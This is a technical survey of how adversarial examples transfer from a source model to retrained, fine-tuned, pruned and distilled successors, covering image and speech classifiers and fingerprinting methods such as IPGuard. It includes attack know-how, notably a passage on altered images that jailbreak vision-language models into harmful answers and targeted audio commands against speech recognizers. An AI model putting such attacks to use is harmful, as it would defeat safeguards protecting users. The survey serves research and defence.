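A final experiment replaced the retrained MNIST networks with random forests, which combine many decision trees. The examples that fooled the networks 8% of the time fooled the forests 74% of the time. If a successor is fragile enough, it can be more vulnerable to attacks made for the source model than a retrained network is, even if it is a very different kind of model.

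### The same digits, flipped and shifted

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, trained 15 models on MNIST. They trained one on the original digits and each of the others on digits changed by a particular flip, rotation or shift. At test time, each model applied its own transformation to the input image. The idea was that an attacker might fool one model but not a vote of all 15.

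Training on mirrored digits is statistically much the same as training on the originals from a new seed, because random starting weights have no preferred direction. The attacks below used 5,000 test images, with the model trained on the original digits as their source.

| Attack | Examples that fooled the source | Average transfer rate to the other 14 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 3,538 | 49.5% | 39% to 60% |
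| PGD | 4,971 | 65.9% | 49% to 76% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2,303 | 8.0% | 5% to 11% |
| DeepFool | 4,844 | 2.3% | 1% to 5% |

FGSM and PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool search for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the image.

Flipping a digit both horizontally and vertically is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, so the "flip both" and "rotate 180" models should have trained on identical images. PGD examples made on the "flip both" model fooled the "rotate 180" model 61% of the time, and 67% transferred the other way. For DeepFool, both rates were below 2%. PGD examples made on the model trained on the original digits fooled one of these two models 75% of the time and the other 57%. With nearly 5,000 examples, sampling error is under one percentage point, so chance differences in training changed the rate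 by 18 points.

### Speech recognizers that share no targeted attacks

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs*, trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recognizer, on the same recordings, each with a different random seed. They chose 98 clips that all the copies transcribed correctly, then altered them until the copy under attack transcribed a command such as "open the door". The Carlini-Wagner attack produced 17,243 such examples and PGD about 240,000. None made another copy output the chosen command. For the Carlini-Wagner examples, the command was not among the other copies' ten most likely transcriptions.

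Abdullah, Warren and colleagues then trained more copies with the same seed, so that the starting weights, data and settings were all the same. Again, no example from this demanding attack transferred. They attribute this to the graphics processors, whose calculations vary slightly from run to run and so gave the copies different decision boundaries.

The experiment measured only targeted success, so a copy that output nonsense instead of the command counted as unharmed. The results therefore don't show that the alterations had no effect on the copies that didn't output the command.

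Some attacks transferred when the target was easier. When the attack aimed for the source model's second most likely transcription of the original clip, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb", 6.5% of the faint alterations and 40% of the louder, high-confidence ones transferred. For the third most likely transcription, the rates were 3% and 31%.

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for the cause of the limited transfer. Removing parts of DeepSpeech left the transfer rate at zero, so they built a much smaller recognizer for the spoken digits one to nine, with about 250,000 weights. They trained five copies of each version with the same seed and kept only adversarial examples that the source model transcribed with more than 99% confidence.

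| Version of the recognizer | Targeted transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 42% |
| Learned sound features instead of hand-designed ones | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of a recurrent one, which carries information from one moment to the next | 88% |
| One label for the whole clip instead of a letter for each short slice | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four spoken digits in a row instead of one | 4% |

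If each digit transfers 42% of the time, independently of the others, all four transfer 0.42⁴, or 3%, of the time, which is close to the result in the last row. At the same rate per word, a five-word command would transfer about 1% of the time, and less often with a realistic vocabulary. Much of the failure on DeepSpeech may therefore come from requiring the whole sentence to be exactly right.

Replacing the recurrent layer helped attacks transfer in the small recognizer. But when Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues trained copies of wav2letter, a large recognizer without recurrent layers, none of their attacks transferred.

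They also report a targeted transfer rate of exactly 100% between MNIST image classifiers trained with the same seed. That figure calls for some caution because the classifiers agreed on only 89% of ordinary digits, and no other MNIST experiment described here produced a transfer rate near 100%.

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that the failed attacks on speech recognizers were too closely fitted to DeepSpeech, and that an alteration's robustness to noise may matter more for transfer than the similarity of the models. It cites an earlier attack, CommanderSong, which added random noise during the search and then transferred from the Kaldi recognizer to iFlytek's. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) later reported targeted attacks that transfer between recognizers with self-supervised pretraining, meaning they first learned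 from recordings without transcripts. The zero therefore applies only to the attacks and recognizers tested.

### Why the rates differ so widely

Transfer seems to depend most on how far an example goes past the old model's decision boundary. On MNIST, examples that barely fooled the source model transferred 2% to 8% of the time in studies by Liao and colleagues and by Katzir and Elovici. PGD attacks, which continued until they reached a large perturbation budget, transferred 66% of the time. CIFAR-10 shows a similar gap. Katzir and Elovici measured 23% transfer for targeted attacks near the boundary, while Nakkiran's PGD attacks reached 52% and 82% on a newly trained network. The networks differed, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap.

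Examples at the old boundary usually fail on a retrained model because the attacker chose a direction in which that boundary was unusually close to the original image. The retrained model's boundary in that direction is usually at a more ordinary distance, so the example falls short of it. If the boundary were equally likely to move closer or farther away, about half of the examples would still work.

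A larger perturbation budget lets an attacker push an example further past the decision boundary. *TREND* (2020), which compared differently seeded models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, found that transfer rose steadily with attack strength. But the budget is only a maximum, so raising it would make no difference to DeepFool, which stops as soon as the label changes.

The number of attack steps matters less for transfer than Kurakin and colleagues' results suggest. They found that FGSM, a single-step method, transferred best, and guessed that iterative attacks overfit to the source model's weights, but did not test this. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) found in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* that iterative attacks usually transferred better, especially between similar architectures. Their iterative attack succeeded more than 90% of the time when transferred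 between VGG networks of 13 and 16 layers.

Kurakin and colleagues' iterative attack took 20 steps of one pixel value each, while Wu and colleagues' took five steps of five pixel values each, with almost identical budgets. The shorter search may have fit the source model less closely, though the architectures also differed.

The choice of denominator also explains part of the disagreement. FGSM presumably succeeds on the more fragile images, which raises its transfer rate. Its lead over the basic iterative method almost disappears in the raw success rates that Kurakin and colleagues reported. In Liao and colleagues' data, PGD produced about 3,300 examples that fooled a typical other model, and FGSM produced about 1,750 from the same 5,000 images.

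Targeted attacks tend to transfer less often when the model has more possible answers. In the speech experiments, increasing the number of words from nine to 30 cut the transfer rate by more than half, although the retrained copies also agreed less often on ordinary clips.

The choice of target label can weaken an attack even when any error counts as success. This may be why the iterative least-likely class method, which targets the least plausible of 1,000 labels, had the lowest transfer rates on Inception v3.

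Attackers can make untargeted examples more robust by randomly varying the image while generating them, but this may not work for targeted examples. One team in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) found that random variation severely reduced its targeted attack's success, even against models whose weights it knew. Without the variation, the attack worked on those models but transferred poorly to others.

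### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of how adversarial examples transfer mostly compare different architectures, so they rarely isolate the effect of the seed. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* is an exception. It found that attacks on Gmail's file-type classifier still worked, but less well, after the classifier was retrained with a new seed.

The evidence is indirect for vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tested attacks between different vision transformers for medical images and measured success rates between 91.1% and 93.4% for every pair. Results for convolutional networks were less uniform. Two copies of one transformer trained with different seeds should have at least as much in common as two different transformers, so attacks probably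 transfer well between them too, but the experiment did not test this.

Moving from convolutional networks to transformers can stop more attacks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) used four convolutional networks to build a standard ensemble attack, which fooled each of them more than 99% of the time. On four networks with transformer layers, the attack's success rate ranged from 32.2% to 67.5%.

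*Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks made on adversarially trained models transferred better than attacks made on ordinary ones. When both the source and the target were adversarially trained vision transformers, the target's accuracy under attack fell to about 12%. If an adversarially trained model's weights leak, attackers may therefore have a better starting point against the next version than an ordinary model would give them.

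To make old attacks less effective, developers could also train several copies with different seeds and release one whose predictions often differ from the old version's, provided it is as accurate. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), which studies groups of models that perform almost equally well on the same data, proves for linear models that attacks transfer better between more similar models. In its experiments with small neural networks, as the transferred attack grew stronger, the models that best withstood it were increasingly unlike the original. The experiments used small datasets such as Iris, a standard table of flower measurements, so it is uncertain how much choosing among seeds would protect a large image classifier.

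## Experiments with successors fine-tuned from the same weights

A car maker usually trains a road-sign classifier once and installs the same copy in every car, so an attacker who extracts the model from one car can make adversarial examples that work on all of them. *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) proposes that each car produce its own replacement models whenever its computer is idle. Training from scratch is slow on such a computer, so the car adds random noise to the factory model's weights and retrains the result on the original data. Song and colleagues call these fine-tuned successors forks.

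### Forks of a factory model

A setting called w controls the noise. The car adds a random number to every weight in a layer, chosen between w times the layer's smallest weight and w times its largest. Retraining stops when accuracy on held-out images has not improved for five epochs. It took 11 or 12 epochs at w = 0.1 and 13 to 18 at w = 0.3, compared with 22 to 44 for training from scratch. A small onboard computer made 20 forks of the road-sign model in about 45 minutes.

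Song and colleagues used small convolutional networks and three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German road signs in 43 classes. They made adversarial examples with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change to an input that makes the model choose a wrong label. All of the examples fooled the factory model. The attack's confidence setting, κ, determines how far the wrong label must outscore every other label on the source model. At κ = 0, which they used for most tests, the attack can stop as soon as the wrong label ties for the highest score.

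On new models, the same examples succeeded 6.7% of the time for MNIST, 7.2% for road signs and 17.3% for CIFAR-10. Song and colleagues trained these models separately with the same architecture rather than forking them, so the figures reflect a change of seed. The figures also include ordinary mistakes. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 20% of unaltered validation images, so much of the 17.3% may be unrelated to the attack. The MNIST network misclassified only 0.6%, so its figure is a better guide to the attack's effect.

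Raising κ made more of the CIFAR-10 examples work on the new model but also distorted the images more. On MNIST the changes were hard to see at κ = 0 and obvious at 45, and at 95 they sometimes erased the digit. *DeepMTD* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2021), a longer version of the work, reports success rates of 7% to 52% on new models, so the rates are not consistently low even for a change of seed.

Song and colleagues focused on how well a group of forks could detect and outvote an attack, but their results also imply a minimum success rate against a single fork. When they ran three forks on each adversarial example, the forks disagreed about half the time. At least one fork must be wrong whenever they disagree, so the three together made at least one mistake for every two examples. The average fork was therefore wrong on at least a sixth of the examples (17%). That is more than twice the rate for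 separately trained models on MNIST and road signs, although the two tests used different mixes of attacks.

The most common answer among several forks can be correct even when many of them are wrong. With 20 forks, it was correct for 98% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 at w = 0.3 and on road signs at w = 0.5. More noise generally gave better protection but made retraining longer. On MNIST the forks did worse, while a vote among models trained from scratch was almost always correct. Song and colleagues conclude that old adversarial examples transfer less well to models trained from scratch than to forks.

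Song and colleagues attribute the weaker MNIST result to larger changes to the images, which had an average length of 1.9, compared with 0.4 on CIFAR-10. This explanation is doubtful, because at κ = 0 the examples in both datasets only just cross the old decision boundary. The MNIST changes were longer because the boundary was farther away. The MNIST forks may instead have drifted back towards the factory model during retraining, a risk that Song and colleagues also mention.

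### One attack and three sets of starting weights

A cleaner comparison keeps the attack and the successor's training data fixed and changes only the starting weights. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) did this with handwritten digits in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*. They trained the source model on the 60,000 images of MNIST and the successor on only 74 labelled images from USPS, a different collection of digits. The successor started from random weights, from the MNIST model, or from a third model trained on house numbers. In the last case, the MNIST model had also started from the house-number model.

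Zhang and colleagues used FGSM, a single-step attack. They scaled pixel values to between −1 and 1 and allowed each to change by up to 0.125, or about 16 on the usual 0–255 scale.

| Starting weights of the USPS model | Accuracy on adversarial examples from the MNIST model | Share that fooled it |
|---|---|---|
| Random | above 80% | below 20% |
| House-number model, also the MNIST model's starting point | 70.6% | 29.4% |
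| The MNIST model | 17.5% | 82.5% |

These shares exclude images that the USPS model got wrong before they were altered, but include examples whether or not they fooled the MNIST model.

Fine-tuning one model directly from the other raised the success rate at least fourfold, with one of the weakest attacks in use. The gap is probably larger than a routine update would produce, since fine-tuning on 74 images tends not to move the weights far. Sharing an ancestor helped much less. The USPS model had few images to pull it away from the house-number model, but the MNIST model had 60,000.

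A USPS model that starts from the MNIST model's weights has in effect also learned from all 60,000 MNIST digits, while one that starts from random weights has seen none. The experiment therefore shows how much direct descent matters, but it does not separate the effect of the original random weights from the effect of the data that later shaped them. The linear model separates the two, but none of the deep-network experiments in this group do.

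As Zhang and colleagues increased the perturbation budget, accuracy fell sharply for models that shared starting weights with the source model but hardly changed for the independent one. The gradient-alignment formula predicts this difference.

In another test, both models started from the same MNIST model, and one then learned house numbers while the other learned synthetic digits on coloured backgrounds. Attacks transferred no better between these models than between independently trained ones, after adjusting for how easily a direct attack fooled each model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that MNIST was too unlike the later data. When they instead fine-tuned models on MNIST, attacks made on the source model worked better if it had learned USPS digits than if it had learned house numbers. A network has less to change when its new task resembles its old one. The general pattern held for a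 five-layer network and a much larger 28-layer one.

Fine-tuning also made models more resistant to new FGSM attacks. A model fine-tuned from house numbers to MNIST digits kept 85% accuracy under direct attack, compared with 51% for a model trained from scratch. But at the largest perturbation budget in the USPS experiment, examples made on the old MNIST model reduced its successor's accuracy more than examples made on the successor itself. A developer who tests an update only with new one-step attacks could therefore judge it safe when the old examples still work. Attacks with more steps would be a better check, because FGSM can fail on a model whose gradients are small near the original image, even if larger changes to the image would fool it.

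### Frozen layers and small added modules

Developers who fine-tune an existing network often leave some of its layers unchanged. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure for building a private "student" network from a public "teacher". The developer copies every layer of the teacher except the last, adds a new last layer to suit the new labels, and freezes the weights of the first K layers during training. K can range from zero, where training changes every layer, to the number of copied layers, where it changes only the new last layer.

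Freezing pretrained weights saves training time and data. Wang and colleagues used a public face recognition network and ten pictures per person to build a recognizer for 65 people that reached 93.5% accuracy. The same architecture trained from random weights did little better than guessing.

Reusing the early layers also passes on a weakness to the student model. Each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so if an altered photograph of a cat produces the same output at layer K as a photograph of a dog, all later layers will process the two photographs identically, however long the developer trains them. In practice the attacker can match the outputs only approximately, because the change to the photograph has to stay small, so retraining the later layers can make a difference. Wang and colleagues found this weakness in student models that recognize faces, irises, traffic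 signs and flowers.

Several later attacks exploit inherited features, the numbers that a network computes from an image before it chooses a label. *Headless Horseman* (2020) used a CIFAR-10 classifier's feature layers, but not its final layer, to reduce the classifier's accuracy by more than 40%. In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) searched for a single alteration that would work on any image, repeating the search for public feature extractors trained by 14 methods. In one group of tests, the alterations fooled classifiers built on these extractors 57% to 94% of the time for CIFAR-10 and 30% to 72% of the time for STL10, a similar set of small photographs.

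Those ranges come from networks of one architecture, so how the public model learned its features matters. Zhou and colleagues also show that fine-tuning can undo a weak attack. Some examples left their correct class in the original feature space but returned to it after fine-tuning moved the decision boundaries. *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), an overview, recommends changing the feature extractor considerably as the most effective defence against attacks of this kind.

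Instead of retraining the last few layers, developers can add small trainable modules to a model. LoRA freezes the old weights and learns compact corrections to some of them, while AdaptFormer adds small trainable branches alongside existing layers. In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared both methods with full fine-tuning by adapting public vision transformers, pretrained on ImageNet, to ten datasets, including cars, birds, food and house numbers. Most of the resulting models were new applications of a public model rather than updates of a deployed one, but the attacker is in much the same position, with full access to the original model and no access to the adapted model's weights.

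The table gives average success rates for a budget of 10/255. NRDM is an older attack that alters each image separately, PAP uses one alteration for all images, and DTA is the attack Zheng and colleagues introduced.

| Attack made on the public model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 51% | 63% | 67% |
| NRDM | 82% | 86% | 93% |
| DTA | 93% | 95% | 95% |

These are raw success rates, so they include mistakes the models make without an attack. Zheng and colleagues also tuned every attack and reported its best result, which biases the figures upward. Still, DTA raised the error rate of many ten-class models to about 90%, the same as random guessing.

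Zheng and colleagues conclude that training small modules leaves a model more vulnerable than full fine-tuning does. The averages support this, but for DTA nearly all of the difference comes from transformers pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from unlabelled images. DTA's success rate on models fine-tuned from these transformers was 88% after full fine-tuning, 94% with LoRA and 96% with AdaptFormer. For transformers pretrained with labels, the order was reversed, but the differences were small.

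In an extreme case, on photographs of house numbers, DTA fooled the fully fine-tuned DINO model 37% of the time, the LoRA version 78% and the AdaptFormer version 90%. These photographs look little like ImageNet pictures, so full fine-tuning may have replaced many of the features that the attack relied on. But the order was reversed for the transformer pretrained with labels, with rates of 90% after full fine-tuning, 82% with LoRA and 77% with AdaptFormer. The number of weights a developer allows to change therefore doesn't reliably predict by itself how many attacks will survive.

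The difference between full fine-tuning and small modules was larger for weaker attacks. PAP's average success on the DINO models was 23% after full fine-tuning, 49% with LoRA and 57% with AdaptFormer. Strong attacks fool nearly every descendant, so their success rates vary little between fine-tuning methods.

Model size may also affect the attack's success. On four of the datasets, DTA's success rate fell from 93% against descendants of a small transformer to 75% against descendants of a large one. This trend needs confirmation because the figures for the middle size don't match the study's main results for the same type of model.

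Some attacks still worked after the network was fine-tuned for a different task. DTA cut the score of a model fine-tuned for semantic segmentation from 48.1 to 15.5. It had less effect on a model fine-tuned for object detection, whose score fell from 51.5 to 35.6.

Training on the old attacks can remove much of the inherited weakness. After ordinary full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, descendants of the transformer pretrained with labels classified about 8% of DTA's images correctly. When Zheng and colleagues included DTA examples in the fine-tuning, accuracy on new ones rose to 88%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell to 90.5%. The defence depended on the developer knowing what kind of attack to train against. Fine-tuning on PAP examples instead gave 97.7% accuracy on unaltered images but only 26% on DTA's images.

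Models fine-tuned from an adversarially trained model inherit fewer weaknesses. In tests with one such starting model, attack success rates stayed below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% with LoRA. The LoRA models were nearly 10 percentage points more vulnerable to DTA, although both kinds had similar accuracy on ordinary images.

### How survival changes as training continues

The smallest update is one more pass through the same data. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* compares snapshots from training and reports transfer scores above 0.93 for all three earlier epochs on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. A score of 1 means equal error rates on the same attacks. Models trained from other seeds scored lower. The score compares overall error rates rather than tracking individual examples, so it isn't quite a transfer rate. All the models were adversarially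 trained, and ordinary ones might behave differently.

The same work reused alterations from one epoch to the next, adding one attack step each time. On CIFAR-10, an alteration built up over ten epochs raised the loss as much as a 12-step attack on the current model alone. On MNIST, an alteration built up over 40 epochs matched a 35-step attack. The old steps evidently kept most of their effect. An attacker who obtained every version could refresh old examples this way with little computation, but this would not test whether the original examples still work.

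Early in training, by contrast, the weights change so much that alterations from one epoch tend to be useless later, so the method periodically discards those it has accumulated. Most deployed models are well past that stage, but a developer who fine-tunes with a high learning rate could move the weights just as far.

The clearest measurement of gradual decline comes from multimodal models, which answer written questions about images. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied images altered to make these models more likely to give harmful answers. Another AI model, Claude 3 Opus, scored how harmful and useful the answers were, so the result is an average rating rather than the share of attacks that worked.

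Schaeffer and colleagues attacked a model after one epoch of training, then tried the same image on later checkpoints of that model. The score was about 87.5% on the attacked checkpoint. The attack kept more of its effect after 1.25 and 1.5 epochs than after two, and by three epochs the score had dropped to about 40%. Without an attack it was about 30%, so

share of the effect remaining = (40 − 30) / (87.5 − 30) ≈ 17%

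Two extra epochs removed about five-sixths of the effect, even though the data stayed the same, whereas three epochs made little difference to the adversarially trained classifiers. One likely reason is that going from one epoch to three triples the total training, while a few more epochs late in a long run change much less. The attacks also have different goals, since an image classifier has to make only one mistake and a multimodal model has to produce a whole harmful answer. In the speech experiments, attacks that required a long, specific output transferred poorly.

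A related test used four multimodal models, none descended from another, that started with the same vision network, language model and random connecting layers. The first was trained on a single dataset, and the others on that dataset plus one or two more. An image made for the first model raised the score on the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first. By the same measure as before, between a third and three-fifths of the effect carried over.

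An adversarial image made for a model trained in one stage had no effect on a model trained in two stages, although both started from the same weights. The common two-stage recipe trains the connecting layers alone first and then trains them together with the language model, while the one-stage version trains both together from the start.

As Schaeffer and colleagues describe them, neither recipe retrains the vision network, so frozen early layers don't guarantee that an attack will survive. Wang's argument applies to attacks that imitate a chosen output at the frozen layer. The multimodal attack targeted the final text, which depends on everything the developer retrained afterwards.

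### Whether stronger attacks account for the higher rates

The low and high figures in these studies mostly measure different things. Song's 7% comes from barely successful examples on separately trained models, while the 93% comes from strong attacks on direct descendants. The two figures also differ in datasets and counting method, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either the attack or the starting weights.

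Attack success depends on both the strength of the attack and whether the target descends from the same weights. In Zhang's experiment, the same one-step attack had a success rate below 20% on an independent model and 82% on a descendant. PAP and DTA had the same budget and the same fully fine-tuned targets, but their average success rates were 51% and 93%, respectively.

An attack's strength depends on more than its budget. PAP succeeded 95% of the time on fully fine-tuned descendants of transformers pretrained with MAE, a method that reconstructs missing parts of images, but only 23% of the time when the ancestor was pretrained with DINO. Zheng and colleagues found a better indicator in the public model's features. The less an altered image's features resembled the original's, the more often the image fooled the descendant. Examples that only just change the old model's answer may leave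 those features almost unchanged.

A simple calculation shows how attack strength and shared weights could work together. Suppose that an adversarial example lies a distance m past the old decision boundary. In the successor, the boundary in that direction lies farther out by an amount that follows a bell curve with average b and standard deviation s. The example still works if m is larger than the shift, so

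chance of survival = Φ((m − b) / s)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. Fine-tuning should make b and s small, while a new seed should make them large. In the table below, the values for the new seed reproduce the 7% that Song measured for barely successful examples, and the values for fine-tuning are only an illustration.

| Successor | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 5 |
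|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned (b = 0.2, s = 0.5) | 34% | 95% | almost 100% |
| New seed (b = 3, s = 2) | 7% | 16% | 84% |

Pushing the example one unit farther affects the fine-tuned model much more than the retrained model, as in Zhang's results with larger budgets. A much stronger attack would fool most fine-tuned and retrained successors, which fits the high transfer rates between seeds in Nakkiran's PGD experiments.

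Fine-tuning should therefore protect best against examples that barely fooled the old model. A direct test would replay weak and strong examples from one source model on a fine-tuned successor and a retrained one, both trained on the same data. Zhang's budget comparison comes closest, but it used only one-step attacks, and its successors were trained on different data than the source model.

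## Fingerprinting tests that compare descendants with independently trained models

A company may suspect that a rival's classifier is a modified copy of its own, but often it can only send inputs to the rival's model and read the outputs. Ordinary photographs provide little evidence of copying, because two good classifiers agree on most of them. Model fingerprinting uses inputs on which independently trained models are unlikely to agree. The company alters a set of images so that its own model gives them particular wrong labels, keeps the images secret, and counts how many of those labels the suspect model repeats.

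The method works only if the altered images keep their wrong labels on modified copies of the owner's model but not on models that others trained independently. Each study therefore tests the same images on both kinds of model, which provides much of the comparison missing from the fine-tuning experiments.

### IPGuard: same data, with and without the old weights

Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *IPGuard*, start from a training image with label i, choose another label j, and change the image to reduce

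max(0, Z_i − Z_j + k) + max(0, largest other score − Z_i)

where Z_i is the model's score for label i. The sum reaches zero once label j leads label i by at least k and label i leads all the others. The image then lies just across the boundary between the two labels, at a depth that k controls. In the version that worked best, j was the label the model considered least likely for the original image. Nothing in the formula limits the size of the change, but on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, its average L2 length was 1.29. That is about 6 per pixel value on the 0–255 scale.

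Cao and colleagues made 100 such images for each of three classifiers. They tested the images on versions of each classifier modified using its original training data, and on independent models. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the independent models included 50 networks with the same architecture and training data but new starting weights. The table gives the match rate, which is the share of the 100 images that the suspect model labels the same way as the owner's model. The last two columns show results for a targeted version of the basic iterative method, which stops as soon as the owner's model gives the wrong label.

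| Suspect model | IPGuard, CIFAR-10 | IPGuard, CIFAR-100 | IPGuard, ImageNet | Basic iterative, CIFAR-10 | Basic iterative, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer fine-tuned | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 39% |
| Last layer reset, then trained alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 32% |
| Last layer reset, then all layers trained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 66% | 10% |
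| Heaviest weight pruning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 77% |
| Heaviest filter pruning | 71% | 99% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| New seed, same architecture | 0–9% | 0–2% | not tested | 0–1% | not tested |
| Other neural networks | 0–3% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0–3% | 0% |

Pruning deletes the smallest weights, or whole filters, and retrains what is left. Cao and colleagues pruned progressively more until accuracy fell by more than three percentage points, and the table shows the last setting before that drop.

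On CIFAR-10, the lowest match rate for a descendant was 71%, and the highest for a network trained from a new seed was 9%. Because the data and architecture were the same, the inherited weights must account for most of this difference. Cao and colleagues call the fourth row "retrain all layers", but only the last layer is reinitialized, and the others start from their old weights. This is a form of fine-tuning, so the result doesn't predict what would happen after retraining from scratch.

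As in the experiment with USPS digits, the descendants inherit the weights of a finished model, so the results cannot show how much the random starting weights matter by themselves. Random starting weights do leave a trace in some networks. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a statistical test could still match each small language model to its own starting weights after training on about 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The test compared the models' internal activity, though, and nobody has shown that adversarial examples exploit the same trace.

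Fine-tuning on the original data is also a mild update. The model has already fitted those images, so it has little reason to change.

### How the choice of inputs widens the gap

For the table, Cao and colleagues used the settings that best separated descendants from independent models, and they chose those settings using the same models that appear in the results. The depth k matters most. As k rises, both groups repeat more of the wrong labels. The descendants gain faster at first, but the independent models catch up later, so the gap is widest at a moderate depth.

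The bell-curve calculation for fine-tuned and retrained successors gives the same pattern. With its illustrative values, the gap between the two survival rates is 27 percentage points for examples on the old boundary, 79 points one unit past it, and 16 points five units past it. A fingerprint designer wants examples at the middle distance, where the gap is largest, but an attacker who expects an update does better to go further past the boundary.

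Part of the gap arises because the tests count a match only when the model predicts the target label, and IPGuard used the least likely label as its target. Match rates near zero are therefore compatible with the much higher untargeted transfer rates that other experiments found between models trained from different seeds.

FGSM, the one-step attack, did poorly at separating descendants from networks trained with a new seed. On CIFAR-10, its match rates were 74% to 92% for descendants and 6% to 66% for the new-seed networks. These rates can include examples on which the attack failed, because the owner records whatever label its model gives. If the owner's model still classifies an example correctly, an independent model that also classifies it correctly counts as a match.

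The Carlini-Wagner attack did as well as IPGuard, with match rates of 100% for all the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models and at most 7% for models trained from new seeds. An ordinary attack can therefore produce an equally wide gap if someone tunes its confidence setting for that purpose. The basic iterative method tells us more about attacks that barely succeed. Almost none of its examples worked on a model trained from a new seed, but on ImageNet, fine-tuning all the layers also stopped 61% of them from working, while every IPGuard example survived.

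### Distillation: shared behaviour without shared weights

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student can start from new random weights and have a different architecture. A thief might use distillation to copy a model through its public interface, and a developer might use it to replace a large model with a smaller one.

Distillation passes on a weakness only if the student's training inputs reveal it. In the two-weight linear example from the theory, the teacher's final weights are (1, 2). A student that starts at (0, −1.5) and copies the teacher's outputs on the two original training inputs ends at (1, −1.5), the same weights as the retrained model, and does not inherit the weakness in the second weight. If the student is also trained on the input (1, 1), for which the teacher outputs 3, the only weights that fit are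 (1, 2), and the student becomes an exact copy of the teacher.

Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, looked for attacks that carry over to distilled students but not to independently trained models. They score each altered image by

conferrability = (share of students fooled) × (1 − share of independent models fooled)

where "fooled" means giving the teacher's wrong label. For CIFAR-10, they trained 18 students and 18 independent models and searched for image changes that scored highly on them. To enter the fingerprint, an image needed a score of at least 0.95. With 18 models of each kind, only an image that fools every student and no independent model can reach that.

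The examples scored nearly perfectly on the models used in the search, but at a perturbation budget of 0.01 they averaged only 0.49 on five new students and five new independent models. They fooled 85% of the new students and 42% of the new independent models. At a budget of 0.15, the rates were 98% and 75%. The search had therefore found something that students inherit, but much of the apparent exclusiveness was specific to the models it used, and the scores on those models overstated the gap between students and independent models by a factor of two.

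Independent models matched the wrong labels far more often here than in Cao and colleagues' tests, partly because those labels were more natural. Many examples were cats labeled as dogs or cars labeled as trucks, mistakes that an independent model may make too.

A second experiment used a ResNet20 as the teacher, a budget of 0.15, and 100 classes of ImageNet32, which contains ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

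| Architecture of the new model | Distilled from the teacher | Trained independently |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 97% | 47% |
| ResNet56 | 99% | 50% |
| DenseNet | 90% | 47% |
| VGG19 | 76% | 34% |
| MobileNetV2 | 97% | 61% |

Distillation roughly doubled the match rate in most rows, even when the student could not have used the teacher's weights. Models fine-tuned directly from the teacher matched 100% of the time, except when Lukas and colleagues reset the last layer and trained the whole network. That version matched 82% of the time, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 56% to 45%.

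IPGuard's images, which were not selected to work on distilled models (students), barely distinguished them from independently trained ones. In Lukas and colleagues' implementation on CIFAR-10, the images succeeded on 17.6% of distilled models and 16.3% of independent ones, whereas descendants that kept the old weights had repeated nearly all of the labels. The linear model suggests that this is because images close to one model's boundary can depend on details that its outputs on ordinary training pictures don't reveal. Consistent with this explanation, students trained on CINIC, a larger dataset that adds pictures from ImageNet, inherited more of the fingerprint than students trained on CIFAR-10, although they were less accurate. The teacher's outputs on pictures it had not trained on presumably revealed more of its peculiarities.

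A student inherits less from its teacher when it has other sources of information. The match rate fell as Lukas and colleagues replaced more of the teacher's labels with correct ones, although the fingerprint still identified students when up to half the labels had been replaced. The fingerprint failed when the student was pretrained on ImageNet32 and then learned from the teacher's labels on CIFAR-10. That student passed 80% accuracy after one epoch, so it may have needed too few updates to pick up the teacher's weaknesses. Adversarial training from scratch on the teacher's labels cut the match rate to 15% at a budget of 0.025.

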